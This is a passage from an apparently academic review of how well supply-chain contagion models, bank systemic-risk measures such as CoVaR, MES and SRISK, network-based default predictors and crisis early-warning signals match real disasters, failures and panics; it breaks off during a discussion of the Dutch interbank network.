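These models leave out inventories. A firm with two months' supply of a part could keep producing for two months, but in the simulation it stops as soon as its supplier does. The rounds of the calculation don't correspond to days or weeks, so an analyst can't use the result to work out how much stock a firm would need.

The models leave out prices. When an input becomes scarce, its price usually rises, so some buyers make do with less and producers with spare capacity make more. In the models, a supplier that can produce only half its normal output delivers half the usual amount to every customer, whether a hospital or a toy shop. Adding prices could reduce the estimated damage, because scarce inputs would tend to go where they are worth most. It could also spread the damage to firms that have never dealt with the failed supplier but buy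 the same input.

Only the market-share factor accounts for replacement suppliers. Firms never form new links, so a supplier that loses a customer never finds another. Firms can't import what they lack either, although in a small, open economy like Hungary's they often could. Because the model treats each firm as making only one product, a furniture maker that runs out of wood stops making metal lamps too.

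Bank losses depend as much on the length of the disruption as on its extent. The lost profit in the formula comes from annual accounts, so it represents a full year's stoppage. Yet the production functions describe the short term, before firms can find new suppliers. In the four-firm example, a three-month stoppage would reduce A's lost profit to 1.5 and B's to 3. Both firms could cover these losses from their liquid funds, so the banks would lose nothing.

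Fialkowski and colleagues describe their risk figures as upper bounds, partly because they assume banks recover nothing from a firm that defaults. If banks recovered half, the losses on loans to firms would be about half as large. But other assumptions make the estimates too low. About 102,000 of the 243,000 firms can't default in the simulation because they lacked income data or already reported losses, negative equity or negative liquidity. Some of these are the firms most likely to fail in a crisis. Banks that lose money also don't cut their lending to firms in the model, though such cuts could cause further defaults.

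The assumption about how easily firms can replace essential inputs probably matters most. Tabachová, Diem and colleagues (2025), in *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system*, estimated how a carbon price of 45 euros per tonne would affect Hungarian firms and their banks. The direct losses came to 1.3 percent of firms' sales and 1.2 percent of bank equity. Cascades of defaults through supply chains could add between 300 and 4,000 percent to these losses, depending on this assumption. Bank losses would then total between about 5 and 49 percent of equity.

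## How supply-chain forecasts compared with earthquakes and the pandemic

A forecast that banks would lose between 5 and 49 percent of their equity gives too wide a range for planning, and only real disruptions can show which assumptions to keep. Researchers have used hurricanes, an earthquake and the COVID-19 pandemic to examine whether damage spreads from firm to firm, whether a model can calculate the total loss, and whether it can identify the most dangerous firms before they fail. Each question needs its own evidence, because a model could get the total right and still identify the wrong firms.

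### Damage that spread after natural disasters

The spread of damage from suppliers to customers is easier to detect after a hurricane than in a recession, because a hurricane can close a supplier without directly hitting a distant customer, while a recession hits both together.

Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), in *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, studied 41 American disasters between 1978 and 2013 that each caused more than $1 billion of damage. They took the supply links from company filings, where listed firms must name any customer that accounts for more than 10 percent of their sales. They compared customers of suppliers headquartered in affected counties with firms whose suppliers had escaped, allowing for each firm's usual growth and for conditions in that quarter. They left out suppliers and customers based within 300 miles of each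 other, since the same disaster could have hit both.

The customers' annual sales growth, which averaged 10 percent, was 2 to 3 percentage points lower a year after the disaster than it would otherwise have been. Their sales did not catch up later. The disaster affected only customers who were trading with the supplier at the time, not former or future ones.

These losses are far larger than they would be if production were linear. The affected suppliers' own sales growth fell by about 4 points, and a supplier typically accounted for about 2.5 percent of its customer's cost of goods sold. With linear production, the customer would lose about 4 percent of 2.5 percent, or 0.1 percent of its output. The actual loss was roughly 20 to 30 times that. Barrot and Sauvagnat think 2.5 percent is an underestimate, but even a share several times higher would leave a large gap. The losses were 4 to 5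 points when the supplier was in an industry with mostly differentiated products, and close to zero otherwise.

The disasters also reduced sales growth by 3.8 percentage points at the customers' other suppliers, which they had not hit directly. The ESRI calculation leaves out this effect. In the American data, the estimated effect on customers' customers was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

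Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2022), in *The Effect of Supply Base Diversification on the Propagation of Shocks*, extended the period to 2017. They found that an affected supplier reduces its customers' sales growth by 30 percent on average, for example from 10 percent to 7. Customers that bought from many suppliers or regions lost less.

Japan's earthquake of March 2011 provides a test of longer chains. The earthquake, the tsunami and the nuclear accident that followed devastated parts of four prefectures that produce 4.6 percent of the country's output. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit agency's records of 750,237 firms and their trading partners. For each firm outside the four prefectures, they counted the links to the nearest firm in the disaster area. The comparison firms were five or more links away. The table shows how many percentage points lower sales growth was in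 the following year at more closely linked firms than at comparison firms in the same prefecture and industry.

| Distance from the disaster area | Customers | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Two links | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Four links | 2.1 | 1.0 |

If some of the damage also reached the comparison firms, the true effects were larger than estimated. Carvalho and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in the year before the earthquake. They also repeated the analysis on a random network in which each firm had the same number of customers but randomly chosen ones, and the effect disappeared. Power cuts probably don't explain the effect, because the pattern was similar in western Japan, where a largely separate grid kept working. Among firms with a single plant, which could not have had a second one in the disaster area, direct customers and suppliers had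 a smaller loss of 2.3 points.

Dozens of disasters in two countries provide strong evidence that damage reaches direct customers, but the evidence that it spreads as far as four links along the supply chain comes from one earthquake.

### Models of the total loss

The four prefectures' growth fell by 2.2 percentage points, which on its own would have lowered national growth by only about 0.1 point. National growth fell by 0.43 points, from 2.6 to 2.2 percent. To find out how much of the gap came from supply links, Carvalho and colleagues built a model of the whole economy in which firms can partly replace one input with another. In the model, the disaster lowered national growth by 0.47 points. When they removed the links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the estimate dropped to 0.21 points.

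The similarity between 0.47 and 0.43 is weak evidence for the model, because Japan's growth rate had a standard deviation of 2.4 points over the previous decade. Other causes could easily have moved it by more than the earthquake's entire effect. The researchers also used sales after the same earthquake to estimate how easily firms replace inputs, so the model's result was not a forecast.

The same applies to a more detailed simulation. Inoue and Todo (2018), in *Firm-level Simulation of Supply Chain Disruption Triggered by Actual and Predicted Earthquakes*, modelled 887,715 Japanese firms day by day, using links from the same credit agency. Unlike the ESRI calculation, the simulation includes inventories:

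1. The earthquake destroys part of the capacity of firms in the damaged area.
2. Each firm produces what its remaining capacity, stocks of inputs and orders allow, whichever is least.
3. A firm that can't fill all its orders shares out what it has, giving priority to customers whose orders have fallen the most.
4. Firms reorder to rebuild their stocks, and damaged firms gradually recover. They recover faster if their trading partners are undamaged.

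Without any recovery, output in the simulation fell almost to zero. Inoue and Todo then tried 8,400 combinations of stock size, length of stoppage and speed of recovery, and kept the one that came closest to Japan's industrial production after the earthquake. In that combination, firms hold nine days of stock on average, stop for six days if damaged, and then repair at most 2.5 percent of the remaining damage each day. Trying so many combinations makes a good match likely, but the fit was still poor in the first two months.

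The simulated loss over a year was 11.4 trillion yen, more than 2 percent of Japan's GDP. This was over four times the estimate by Carvalho and colleagues for the same event, although both models used the same agency's records. One reason may be that Inoue and Todo matched their model to an index of mining and manufacturing, which depend heavily on parts. They acknowledge that it may exaggerate the loss, and they saw no change in GDP itself.

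Both teams also used their models to forecast future earthquakes. Carvalho and colleagues combined theirs with official hazard maps for the Tokai region, an industrial centre. Over 30 years, an earthquake there has a probability above 50 percent of lowering GDP growth by 0.48 points, and above 10 percent of lowering it by up to 2.17 points. Inoue and Todo simulated a larger disaster along the Nankai Trough, south of Japan's main island. Its direct damage was 12 times that of the 2011 earthquake, but the total loss was only 4.5 times as large, because many firms lost several inputs at once and a firm that has already stopped production loses no more output when another input runs out. These forecasts cannot be tested until such an earthquake happens.

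### A forecast made during the pandemic

In May 2020, before official figures for the second quarter were available, Anton Pichler, Marco Pangallo and three other researchers published a forecast of the pandemic's effect on Britain's economy, using a model of links between industries. They estimated how far the lockdown would directly reduce each industry's labour and demand, then traced the resulting shortages and lost orders. Industry analysts had told them which inputs were essential to each industry. The model predicted that GDP in the second quarter of 2020 would be about 21.5 percent below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate of the fall was about 22 percent.

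This is better evidence than a match found afterwards, but it is only one total for one country in one quarter. Much of the loss came directly from the lockdown, so a model with accurate estimates of those direct effects could come close to the total even if it modeled the supply links poorly. Errors in different industries can also cancel out in the total.

An accurate national total doesn't show which firms will be in trouble. In *Building an alliance to map global supply networks*, Pichler et al. (2023) estimate that supply disruptions in 2021 cost about 2 percent of world GDP. They consider it impossible to predict from industry data how damage will spread between firms. The firm-level comparison for Hungary, in which the more detailed model came closer to the actual recession, was made afterward.

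### Supply links that changed under stress

Most of these models keep supply links fixed, although firms look for new partners when old ones fail. An earlier version of the Japanese study by Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with partners in the disaster area tended to start trading with new partners.

Mancini, Lengyel and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution and determinants of firm-level systemic risk in local production networks*, calculated the ESRI each year from 2015 to 2022 for all but the smallest firms headquartered in Budapest, where 29 percent of Hungarian firms are based. The network grew from 10,745 firms to 30,098.

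A firm's ESRI can change because the firm has grown or because its links have changed. To separate the two, Mancini and colleagues compared the real network with a null model, a set of random networks that preserves only chosen features of the real one. On average, their null model keeps each firm's total sales, its purchases from each industry, and the number of links from each industry, but it otherwise assigns partners at random. Suppose a bakery buys flour worth 10, and the only two millers have sales of 90 and 30. In the null model, the bakery buys an average of 7.5 from the large miller and 2.5 from the small one, even if it really buys everything from the small one. The researchers generated 100 such networks for each year and averaged each firm's ESRI over them.

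From 2015 to 2017, the average ESRI was about the same in the real and random networks. From 2018, it was higher in the random networks, and the gap widened from 2020 to 2022 as the real average fell and the random one rose. In 2015, about ten firms had real and random values that differed by more than 5 percentage points of output. In 2021, about 40 did, with some differences as large as 20 points.

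The riskiest firms also changed. Mancini and colleagues examined the riskiest 0.1 percent each year, about 11 to 30 firms. The failure of any one of them could cut the local network's output by roughly 10 to 15 percent. Most industries in this group became less risky, but the risk of postal services rose steeply because lockdowns made deliveries essential to trade. The random networks did not reproduce this rise and did not identify most of the riskiest firms during the pandemic.

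Mancini and colleagues conclude that firms adapted by choosing new partners, and that their separate decisions made the whole network more resilient. Changes in reporting rules are another possible explanation. Hungary introduced real-time invoice reporting in 2018 and abolished the reporting threshold in 2020, the year the pandemic began. The researchers applied the 2015 threshold to every year, but they accept that this may not fully remove the effect of these changes. The ESRI is also calculated by simulation, so a lower value doesn't prove that the economy would have survived a real failure better.

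The results show that models with fixed links can be misleading. A supervisor who used the 2019 network in 2021 would have underestimated the systemic risk of the postal firms and overestimated that of many others. Reconstructing the network from up-to-date totals would not have solved the problem, because the null model does essentially that and was least accurate in the crisis.

Analysts can reasonably treat supply links as fixed when estimating the first months of a disruption. American customers lost sales for good after a disaster, and Japanese firms were still growing more slowly in the following year, so new partners did not replace the lost supplies quickly enough. Fixed links are not a reasonable assumption for ranking firms for the years ahead.

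### Naming the most dangerous firms in advance

None of these studies tests whether a model can identify in advance the firms whose failure would do the most damage. A direct test would need a list of such firms drawn up beforehand, enough later failures of firms both on and off the list, and a measurement of the damage from each. Very critical firms rarely fail, and when one fails during a wider crisis, the damage it causes is hard to separate from the other effects of the crisis.

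Supply-chain models disagree about how often the failure of a single firm causes large losses. Inoue and Todo simulated the destruction of 7,332 Japanese firms one at a time, with no recovery. About 87 percent of the failures cost less than 0.001 percent of a year's value added, but around 10 percent cost more than a tenth of a year's value added. In the Hungarian network of 2017, fewer than 0.2 percent of firms had an ESRI above 1 percent. The studies differ in country, measure and assumptions about replacing suppliers, and those assumptions made a large difference to the Hungarian results.

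Past disasters could provide a partial test. An analyst could calculate every supplier's ESRI from the network as it stood before a disaster, then check whether customers lost more when the affected supplier had a high value than when it had a low one. Barrot and Sauvagnat did something similar, but instead of the ESRI, which uses market share, they used simpler signs that a supplier is hard to replace. Customers lost about 4 percentage points of sales growth when the affected supplier spent heavily on research or held many patents, and about 2 points, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero, when it did not.

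## Did the measures pick out the banks that later failed?

Listed banks have failed more often than critical factories, and there are long records of their share prices and accounts. Researchers can therefore test CoVaR, MES and SRISK more directly than the ESRI, by ranking banks before a crisis and checking which ones then got into trouble. These tests show how well the measures identify vulnerable banks, but not whether the banks that got into trouble also harmed others.

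### How a backtest works

1. Calculate the measure for every bank, using only data from before the event. Otherwise the crisis itself would raise the scores of the banks it hit.
2. Record what happened to each bank afterwards, such as failure or a loss of deposits.
3. Rank the same banks by simple benchmarks such as size and leverage. A complicated measure is worth the trouble only if it does better than these.
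4. Compare each ranking with the outcomes.

Many researchers compare the scores of failed and surviving banks using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed bank had a higher score than a randomly chosen surviving one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table gives an invented example with six banks.

| Bank | Measure before the crisis | Leverage before the crisis | Outcome |
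|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 30 | Failed |
| B | 5 | 15 | Failed |
| C | 7 | 20 | Survived |
| D | 3 | 25 | Survived |
| E | 2 | 12 | Survived |
| F | 1 | 10 | Survived |

Two failing banks and four survivors make eight pairs. On the measure, failing bank A scores higher than all four survivors and failing bank B higher than three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. On leverage, A also scores higher than all four, but B scores higher than only two, so the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75. The difference comes from one pair, so an AUC based on few failures is a rough estimate.

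The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the banks, so multiplying every score by ten would not change it. A high AUC is also compatible with many false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 banks fail, and a supervisor sets a threshold that flags eight of them and a tenth of the survivors. Only about 7 percent of the 107 flagged banks then fail.

### Eight panics in New York

In *Back to the Future* (2018; journal version 2020), Brownlees, Chabot and colleagues tested CoVaR and SRISK on New York banks between 1866 and 1933. Christian Brownlees co-invented SRISK, so he was testing his own measure.

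The United States had no federal deposit insurance in this period. Panics were frequent, and depositors took their money out of the banks they expected to fail, so deposit losses are a usable sign of distress. The New York Clearing House, an association of the city's banks, published its members' balance sheets every week. The researchers collected these from old newspapers and matched them with share prices for 92 institutions.

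They studied panics that began in 1873, 1884, 1890, 1893, 1907, 1914, 1921 and 1931. For each one, they calculated the measures as of one, three and six months before it began, using the previous five years of data. The outcome was each bank's largest fall in deposits during the four months after the panic began, as a share of the falls at all the banks.

In some cases, the measures gave high ranks to banks that later lost the most deposits. In 1873, Fourth National Bank, which had ties to railway investors, lost the most after ranking first on SRISK and seventh on CoVaR. In 1907, the National Bank of Commerce lost the most after ranking first on SRISK and third on CoVaR. Until the crisis began, it had been lending to the Knickerbocker Trust Company, which was at the centre of that panic.

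In 1893, by contrast, the rankings had little visible relation to the losses, perhaps because the worst runs were in cities such as Chicago and Omaha. The 1907 panic also shows how much the results depend on which institutions are in the sample. Depositors withdrew money from trust companies, which the researchers left out, and moved much of it into Clearing House banks. A supervisor who watched only those banks would have thought the system fairly stable.

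Across all the panics, banks with higher CoVaR or SRISK lost more deposits, even when the measures were taken up to six months earlier. When the researchers controlled for size, leverage, volatility, beta and VaR, SRISK still added information. CoVaR did so only when they left out VaR, which is much simpler to calculate. Leverage alone was a poor guide.

Size alone ranked the banks about as well as CoVaR and SRISK did, partly because the researchers measured the outcome by the amount each bank lost rather than the share. A bank that loses 10 of its 100 in deposits counts as harder hit than one that loses 5 of its 10, although the second is probably closer to failure. The researchers also scaled CoVaR by each bank's share of total market value, so size affects both the measure and the outcome. SRISK's advantage after controlling for size is therefore better evidence than the raw rankings.

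CoVaR and SRISK worked about as well in eight economic contractions without a panic as they did in the panics. The measures had no predictive power in the eight periods when deposits grew most. Brownlees and colleagues conclude that they pick up worsening conditions in general rather than panics specifically. A supervisor would therefore learn little from the rankings in good years, when banks have the most time to raise capital.

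SRISK also forecasts how much capital a bank would lack. The researchers calculated each bank's shortage from its share price and debts at the end of the panic and compared this with the forecast. The two were strongly related in every panic except 1873, but each extra dollar of predicted shortage typically went with about two extra dollars of actual shortage. The amounts matched only in 1931. SRISK assumes a fixed market fall, here 10 percent, so the forecast can be right only if the actual fall is similar. The strong relation is also less impressive because the same formula, with much the same debts, produces both numbers.

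Adding up CoVaR or SRISK over all the banks gave only weak forecasts of the fall in total deposits.

### American bank failures from 1959 to 2023

Acharya and colleagues used actual failures as the outcome. They too were partly testing their own work, since Viral Acharya helped develop MES and SRISK, and his coauthor Markus Brunnermeier co-invented CoVaR. Of the 1,131 listed banking groups in their 1959–2023 sample, 51 failed, meaning that the group or one of its banks closed or was rescued with assistance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the American deposit insurer.

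The table gives the AUC for predicting failure within a year, in the 2024 working paper and the 2025 version of the article.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SRISK divided by the market value of equity | 0.911 | 0.910 |
| Leverage at market value | 0.887 | 0.880 |
| MES and leverage at market value | 0.880 | 0.866 |
| Book equity divided by assets | 0.815 | – |

SRISK had the highest AUC, but leverage alone came close. Both use the share price, which tends to collapse as a bank approaches failure. In the earlier SRISK example, halving the share price of the bank with debts of 900 raises its SRISK from 17 to 89 percent of its equity. Among the banks that failed, this ratio was clearly above its earlier level only in the last three quarters before the final report. CoVaR and MES started rising six to eight quarters before, but rose less. SRISK therefore succeeds partly because the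 share price already reflects what investors believe about a bank in trouble.

The researchers then added other measures to an accounting model by Correia, Luck and Verner (2024), which uses a bank's profits, its reliance on time deposits and its recent growth.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Accounting model alone | 0.841 |
| With MES | 0.885 |
| With book equity divided by assets | 0.892 |
| With MES and leverage at market value | 0.898 |

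Book equity raised the AUC almost as much as the best market measures did, so most of the improvement doesn't require share prices. The two tables use different numbers of observations, so the 0.898 doesn't mean that adding accounting data makes SRISK worse. Letting each variable's effect change with the gap between corporate and government bond yields raised the AUC to 0.852 for the accounting model and 0.919 for the best combination.

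All these figures are in-sample, because the researchers calculated the AUC on the same failures they used to fit their models. This usually makes a model look better than it would on new data. The effect is small for a single measure, because fitting one variable doesn't change the order of the banks. It is larger for the accounting model and the combinations, which have several variables fitted to only 51 failures. Researchers also devised SRISK after the 2008 crisis, so they already knew about some of the failures that it ranks well.

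The AUC also mixes differences between banks with differences between years. The researchers pooled all the years, so some pairs compare a bank that failed in 2009 with one that survived 1997. Almost every bank had a much higher SRISK in 2009 than in 1997, which makes such pairs easy to rank correctly. The pooled AUC may therefore overstate how well SRISK would have helped a supervisor in 2009 identify the banks that would fail that year.

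Their tests on share prices avoid this problem by comparing institutions within the same period of stress. Institutions with higher measures beforehand generally had more volatile share prices and lower returns. The relation was statistically significant, but the best combination of market measures explained only about 4 percent of the differences in volatility between banks and 1 percent of the differences in returns. CoVaR predicted volatility much better in the Great Depression and the 2008 crisis than in milder episodes.

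In the 2025 version, Acharya and colleagues also tested how well the measures predicted failure within three and five years. The accounting model did better than any market measure alone, with AUCs of 0.810 at three years and 0.771 at five. Combining the accounting model with leverage and CoVaR, MES or a similar measure gave the best results at every horizon.

According to the working paper, the measures predict stress over time as well as across institutions, but the 2025 version describes its approach as "not designed to forecast crises" and takes a period of stress as given.

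### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

The 51 failures include Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank, which failed in the spring of 2023. The overall AUC of 0.911 is not good evidence that SRISK picked out these three, because it would be the same if SRISK had ranked them no better than chance and had an AUC of 0.937 for the other 48.

MES and SRISK might also be expected to perform poorly because they assume a market fall, but between January and May 2023 the S&P 500 rose 2.5 percent and an index of financial shares fell only 3 percent. Silicon Valley Bank failed because depositors ran, many of them with balances above the deposit insurance limit. Acharya and colleagues tested how well the measures predict the loss of uninsured deposits, and this was the only outcome that the accounting model predicted better than every market measure did.

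Credit Suisse, which UBS took over in March 2023, can't appear in this backtest because the FDIC does not insure Swiss banks. Anyone extending the test to Europe would have to decide whether a takeover arranged by the authorities counts as a failure, since Credit Suisse never went bankrupt.

### Were the forecast losses the right size?

In October 2014, the European Banking Authority published a stress test in which no French bank fell short of capital. A day later, Viral Acharya told the Financial Times that French banks would be almost $400 billion short of capital in a crisis. No such crisis followed, so nobody could check either claim directly.

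In *Backtesting Marginal Expected Shortfall and Related Systemic Risk Measures* (2020), Banulescu-Radu, Hurlin and colleagues use ordinary bad days to test the models behind such figures. On each day when the market loses more than its forecast 5 percent VaR, the bank gets a score between 0 and 1. The score is close to 1 if the bank's loss was near the worst end of the range the model predicted for such a day, and close to 0 if it was near the best end. On all other days the score is 0.

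If the model is right, 5 percent of trading days are bad market days, and the bank's average score on those days is 0.5. Over 250 trading days, the expected total score is 250 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 6.25. If the market's loss instead exceeds its VaR on 25 days and the bank's average score on those days is 0.6, the total is 15, and the analyst would reject the model for understating the risk. A separate test checks whether high scores come in clusters, which would mean that the model adjusts too slowly.

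The researchers applied these tests to as many as 95 large American financial firms from 2005 to 2016. In 2008 and 2009, they rejected the one-day forecasts for 20 to 40 percent of the firms, and for up to 80 percent when they used 500 days of data instead of 250. The rejections for Lehman Brothers were severe just before its bankruptcy. In calmer years, the researchers rarely rejected the forecasts. The results for CoVaR were similar.

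The researchers did not reject the one-month forecasts of MES and SRISK, which they take as a sign that these are more reliable. This is limited evidence, because a year of trading contains only 11 separate 22-day months. They used overlapping months to get more observations, but these share most of their days, so each adds less new information.

Forecasts can fail these tests and still rank banks correctly. If a model understated every bank's loss by half, the ranking and the AUC would not change. But a 2014 study by Idier and co-authors, also cited by Banulescu-Radu and colleagues, tested the ranking and found that some standard balance-sheet ratios predicted large share-price losses in an actual crisis better than MES did.

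### An Indian bank failure as a natural experiment

None of the measures above uses the debts between banks. To test whether vulnerable banks can be identified from those debts, a researcher needs a failure whose cause the other banks did not share. Otherwise, common exposure could explain the other banks' problems.

Iyer and Peydro (2011), in *Interbank Contagion at Work*, found that banks with larger exposures to the failed Indian bank described earlier suffered larger runs, and that the effect was stronger at banks that were already weak. The failed bank had collapsed suddenly, for reasons specific to it. Links among the surviving banks spread the trouble further.

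Banks that chose to lend to the failed bank might still have been worse managed than others. To address this, *Interbank Contagion*, an earlier version of the study, uses each bank's lending to all the other banks in the market. A bank that lends a lot in general is likely to have lent more to the failed bank too. If this general lending also predicts the withdrawals, a bad decision about one borrower is a less likely explanation.

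This is the best evidence that actual debts help predict which banks will suffer. It covers one failure in one country, and the main outcome is withdrawals, not default. The exposures would have helped a supervisor who already knew which bank was about to fail, but they could not have shown that the bank would fail.

### Do trade links show which firms will default?

Firms default far more often than banks, so researchers have many more cases to learn from, but several recent studies of business links use no data on defaults.

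Pirogova, Mancini and colleagues (2026), in *Topology as information*, collected data on the bank loans of 113 large Italian corporate groups and 175 individual firms from their 2022 accounts. Firms' existing ties to banks predicted which of them got loans, and how much, better than their profits or collateral did. This may mean that banks treat other banks' loans as a sign that a borrower is sound. The study doesn't show whether they are right to, because it didn't track which firms defaulted.

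Madugula, Esteva de la Rosa and Shankar (2026), in *Beyond Invoice Volumes*, analysed 749,952 Romanian invoices from 2012 to 2023. Their network score combined the amounts each firm had coming due with those of its trading partners. One firm with invoices worth only 160,000 euros had a score of 61.6 million euros because of its partners. Adding the score to a firm's own figures did not reliably improve forecasts of the invoices it would have coming due the next month. The data don't show whether firms paid their invoices, so the study did not test whether the score predicts default.

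Two of the studies they review do concern risk. Berloco and colleagues (2021) added measures of trade-credit links to balance-sheet data on an Italian bank's business customers, and their model caught a substantially larger share of the bankruptcies. Asgharian and colleagues (2022) found that a central position in a network of shared loans mainly amplifies a firm's own risk and is not a risk in itself.

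Firms with more links can also be less likely to default. In *Credit Risk Analysis for SMEs Using Graph Neural Networks in Supply Chain* (2025), small firms with more than ten supply-chain partners had less than half the default risk of less connected ones. Larger and older firms tend to have more partners, so the partners may not be the reason for the lower risk.

In *DefaultGNN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with real defaults, matching electronic tax invoices from South Korea with default records for 2018 to 2023. In most years, the data cover more than 800,000 firms, about 1 percent of which defaulted in the following year. Firms were more likely to default if a customer or supplier had defaulted. The difference was much larger when that partner accounted for at least half of the firm's monthly trade.

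Their model is a graph neural network, a type of machine-learning model that works as follows:

1. Describe each firm by a list of numbers, such as its sales, purchases and industry.
2. Replace each firm's numbers with a weighted mix of its own and its partners' numbers, giving more weight to larger trades.
3. Repeat the step, so that the numbers also reflect the partners' partners.
4. Adjust the weights until the final numbers separate firms that defaulted from firms that did not.

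DefaultGNN does this once for the risk that customers don't pay and once for the risk that suppliers don't deliver, and then combines the results. The researchers trained it on 70 percent of the firms, used 10 percent to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 20 percent. They report accuracy ratios, which equal 2 × AUC − 1. The table converts the 2021 results into AUC.

| Model | All firms | Firms with no earlier default |
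|---|---|---|
| Best model without the network | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Basic graph network, customers only | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| DefaultGNN | 0.79 | 0.74 |

The results for the other years were similar. Trade links therefore added information about which firms would default, and even a basic network model captured most of it.

It is less clear that the information is about contagion. Giving the simpler models a count of each firm's defaulted partners hardly improved them. If losses from defaulted partners explained the network model's advantage, the count should have helped more. The network model may instead be using the partners' size and industry as clues about the firm itself.

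In the main test, the researchers trained the model partly on defaults from the year it was predicting, which a lender could not have done. They therefore also trained it on 2018 data alone and tested it on each year up to 2023. It still predicted well and did better than the simpler models.

None of the models in the comparison used the firms' financial statements, so the table doesn't show whether links add anything to good accounts. A check with Techfin Ratings, a Korean credit rating agency, comes closer to testing this, because the agency's own score uses financial data. Adding DefaultGNN's score would have let lenders approve 58.5 percent of companies instead of 51.6 percent, with the same default rate of 0.41 percent among those approved. The researchers describe the data in the check as unseen, but it starts in 2018 and the model was trained on 2018 to 2020, so the periods overlap.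 Techfin Ratings and the company that supplied the invoices helped fund the study, and three of its authors work for them.

### Models that learned from simulations

Machine-learning models for banks are harder to train because there are too few failures to learn from, so some researchers use simulated outcomes instead. *DeXposure-FM* (2026) describes two examples. Balmaseda and colleagues found that a graph neural network was far better than other methods at identifying systemically important banks, but the banks and their network were simulated. Gonon and colleagues trained a model to estimate the least capital that would make a banking system safe, using clearing calculations like Eisenberg and Noe's.

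High accuracy in such a test means the model has learned to reproduce the simulation. If the simulation assumes that failed banks repay nothing, the model will predict the large cascades that result. The model can save computing time, but it adds no evidence about which real banks will fail.

Other researchers predict an outcome that they can observe more often than failure. *A Temporal Multiplex Graph Neural Network for Systemic Risk Transmission* (Umeorah and Fadina, 2026) forecasts short-term changes in banks' CDS spreads better than standard methods do. Its network links banks that have similar finances or whose liquidity moves together, so it doesn't record who owes what to whom.

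*Prediction of Bank Credit Ratings using Heterogeneous Topological Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in lending networks estimated by other methods, banks linked by loans were often not alike, which made their credit ratings harder to predict. A basic graph neural network averages each bank with its neighbours, which works best when neighbours are alike. In a core-and-periphery market like Germany's, most small banks have links mainly to a few large ones, so averaging would blur the differences that a rating depends on.

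## Did the measures warn that a crisis was coming?

A supervisor who knows which banks are weakest still has to judge whether a crisis is near. CoVaR and SRISK helped little with this in the New York panics. Other researchers have looked for warnings in patterns of interbank loans, lending between countries and credit growth. Crises, like bank failures, are so rare that even a good signal gives mostly false alarms.

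### How often a good signal is wrong

Suppose that 4 percent of country-years (one country in one year) come just before a crisis. Suppose also that a signal catches 80 percent of them and gives a false alarm in 20 percent of quiet years. In 1,000 country-years, the results would be:

| | Crisis follows | No crisis follows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 192 | 224 |
| No alarm | 8 | 768 | 776 |
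| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 224 alarms, or 14 percent, are followed by a crisis. The signal is still informative, because the probability of a crisis without an alarm is 1 percent. For half the alarms to be right, the signal would have to give false alarms in only about 3 percent of quiet years.

As with predicted links between banks, the share of correct predictions hides this problem. The signal is right in 800 of the 1,000 country-years, but a forecaster who never warned of a crisis would be right in 960. *Machine learning as an early warning system to predict financial crisis*, which uses financial networks, reports that its methods were 98.8 percent effective. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing how rare the predicted event was.

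The share of years that precede a crisis depends on the countries, the period and the definition of a crisis. *Grouped fixed effects regularization for binary choice models* (2025) tests a statistical method on data with 69 crises in 990 observations, or 7 percent. At that rate, 23 percent of the signal's alarms would be correct.

### Choosing the threshold

Most models produce a probability, and the supervisor has to decide how high it must be to count as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more crises but gives more false alarms, so the best choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. Missing a crisis can lead to bailouts and a long recession, while a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary investigation, or it may cause banks to cut their lending needlessly.

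If a missed crisis costs M and a false alarm costs F, a warning is worthwhile when the probability of a crisis is above F / (F + M). This threshold is 20 percent if a missed crisis costs four times as much as a false alarm, and 10 percent if it costs nine times as much. The signal in the example gives six false alarms for every crisis it catches, so following it is worthwhile only if a missed crisis costs more than six times as much as a false alarm.

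*Interconnectedness of the banking sector as a vulnerability to crises* (Peltonen, Rancan and Sarlin) compares a model with two policies that don't need one, never warning and always warning. The table makes the same comparison for the 1,000 country-years, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1.

| Policy | Total cost if a missed crisis costs 4 | Total cost if a missed crisis costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
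| Never warn | 160 | 360 |
| Always warn | 960 | 960 |
| Follow the signal | 224 | 264 |

If a missed crisis counts as a loss of 9, following the signal reduces the total loss by 96 compared with never warning. A perfect forecast would reduce it by 360, so the signal achieves 27 percent of the possible reduction, a share that Peltonen and colleagues call the model's usefulness. If a missed crisis counts as a loss of 4, the supervisor would do better to ignore the signal.

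### The Dutch interbank network before 2008

Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, looked for a warning in how Dutch banks lent to one another. For each of the 44 quarters from 1998 to 2008, their data show which of about 100 banks had exposures of more than 1.5 million euros to one another, but not how large those exposures were.

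The numbers of banks and links hardly changed, even in 2008, and neither did the density of the network, its core or its periphery. The researchers therefore counted smaller patterns, such as pairs of banks that lend to each other, and compared each count with its average over the random networks of a null model. They expressed the difference in standard deviations, as a z-score.

Suppose a network has 1,000 links, and in 260 of them the borrower also lends to the lender. If the random networks average 250 such links, with a standard deviation of 20, the z-score is 0.5, which is unremarkable. If the count in the real network falls to 200, the z-score is −2.5, which would rarely happen by chance.

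The result depended on the null model:

- **Random networks with the same total number of links:** Pairs of banks that lend to each other were much more common than expected until the end of 2007, and then their number dropped abruptly. This marks the crisis but gives no warning of it.
- **Random networks in which each bank also keeps its own number of lenders and borrowers:** The z-scores stayed small from 1998 to 2004. They changed sign in the first quarter of 2005 and then moved gradually away from zero until 2008.

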